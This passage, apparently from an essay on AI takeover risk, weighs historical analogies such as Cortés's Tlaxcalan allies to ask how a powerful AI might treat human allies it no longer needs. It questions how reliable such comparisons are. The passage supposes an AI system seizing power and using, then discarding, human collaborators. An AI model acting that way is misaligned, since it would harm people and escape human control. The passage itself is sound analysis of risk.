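The Spanish conquest of Mexico is more useful as evidence about how allies are treated. Cortés had thousands of allies from Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and could hardly have won without them. Spain later granted the Tlaxcalans privileges that other native peoples lacked, but it still needed them long after the conquest. In 1591 it sent 400 Tlaxcalan families to help settle its northern frontier. Their treatment is encouraging evidence about allies who remain useful, but it cannot show how an AI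 system would treat allies it no longer needed.

The choice of examples also favours pessimism, because famous conquests are easier to find than islands that a stronger society left alone. Jedlička, who uses many historical comparisons himself, treats them mainly as a way to notice patterns and does not expect AI to repeat any of them exactly. Even that use becomes difficult if the difference in power is large enough. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human strength, because theories of war do not apply to encounters as unequal as a person stepping on an ant-hill.
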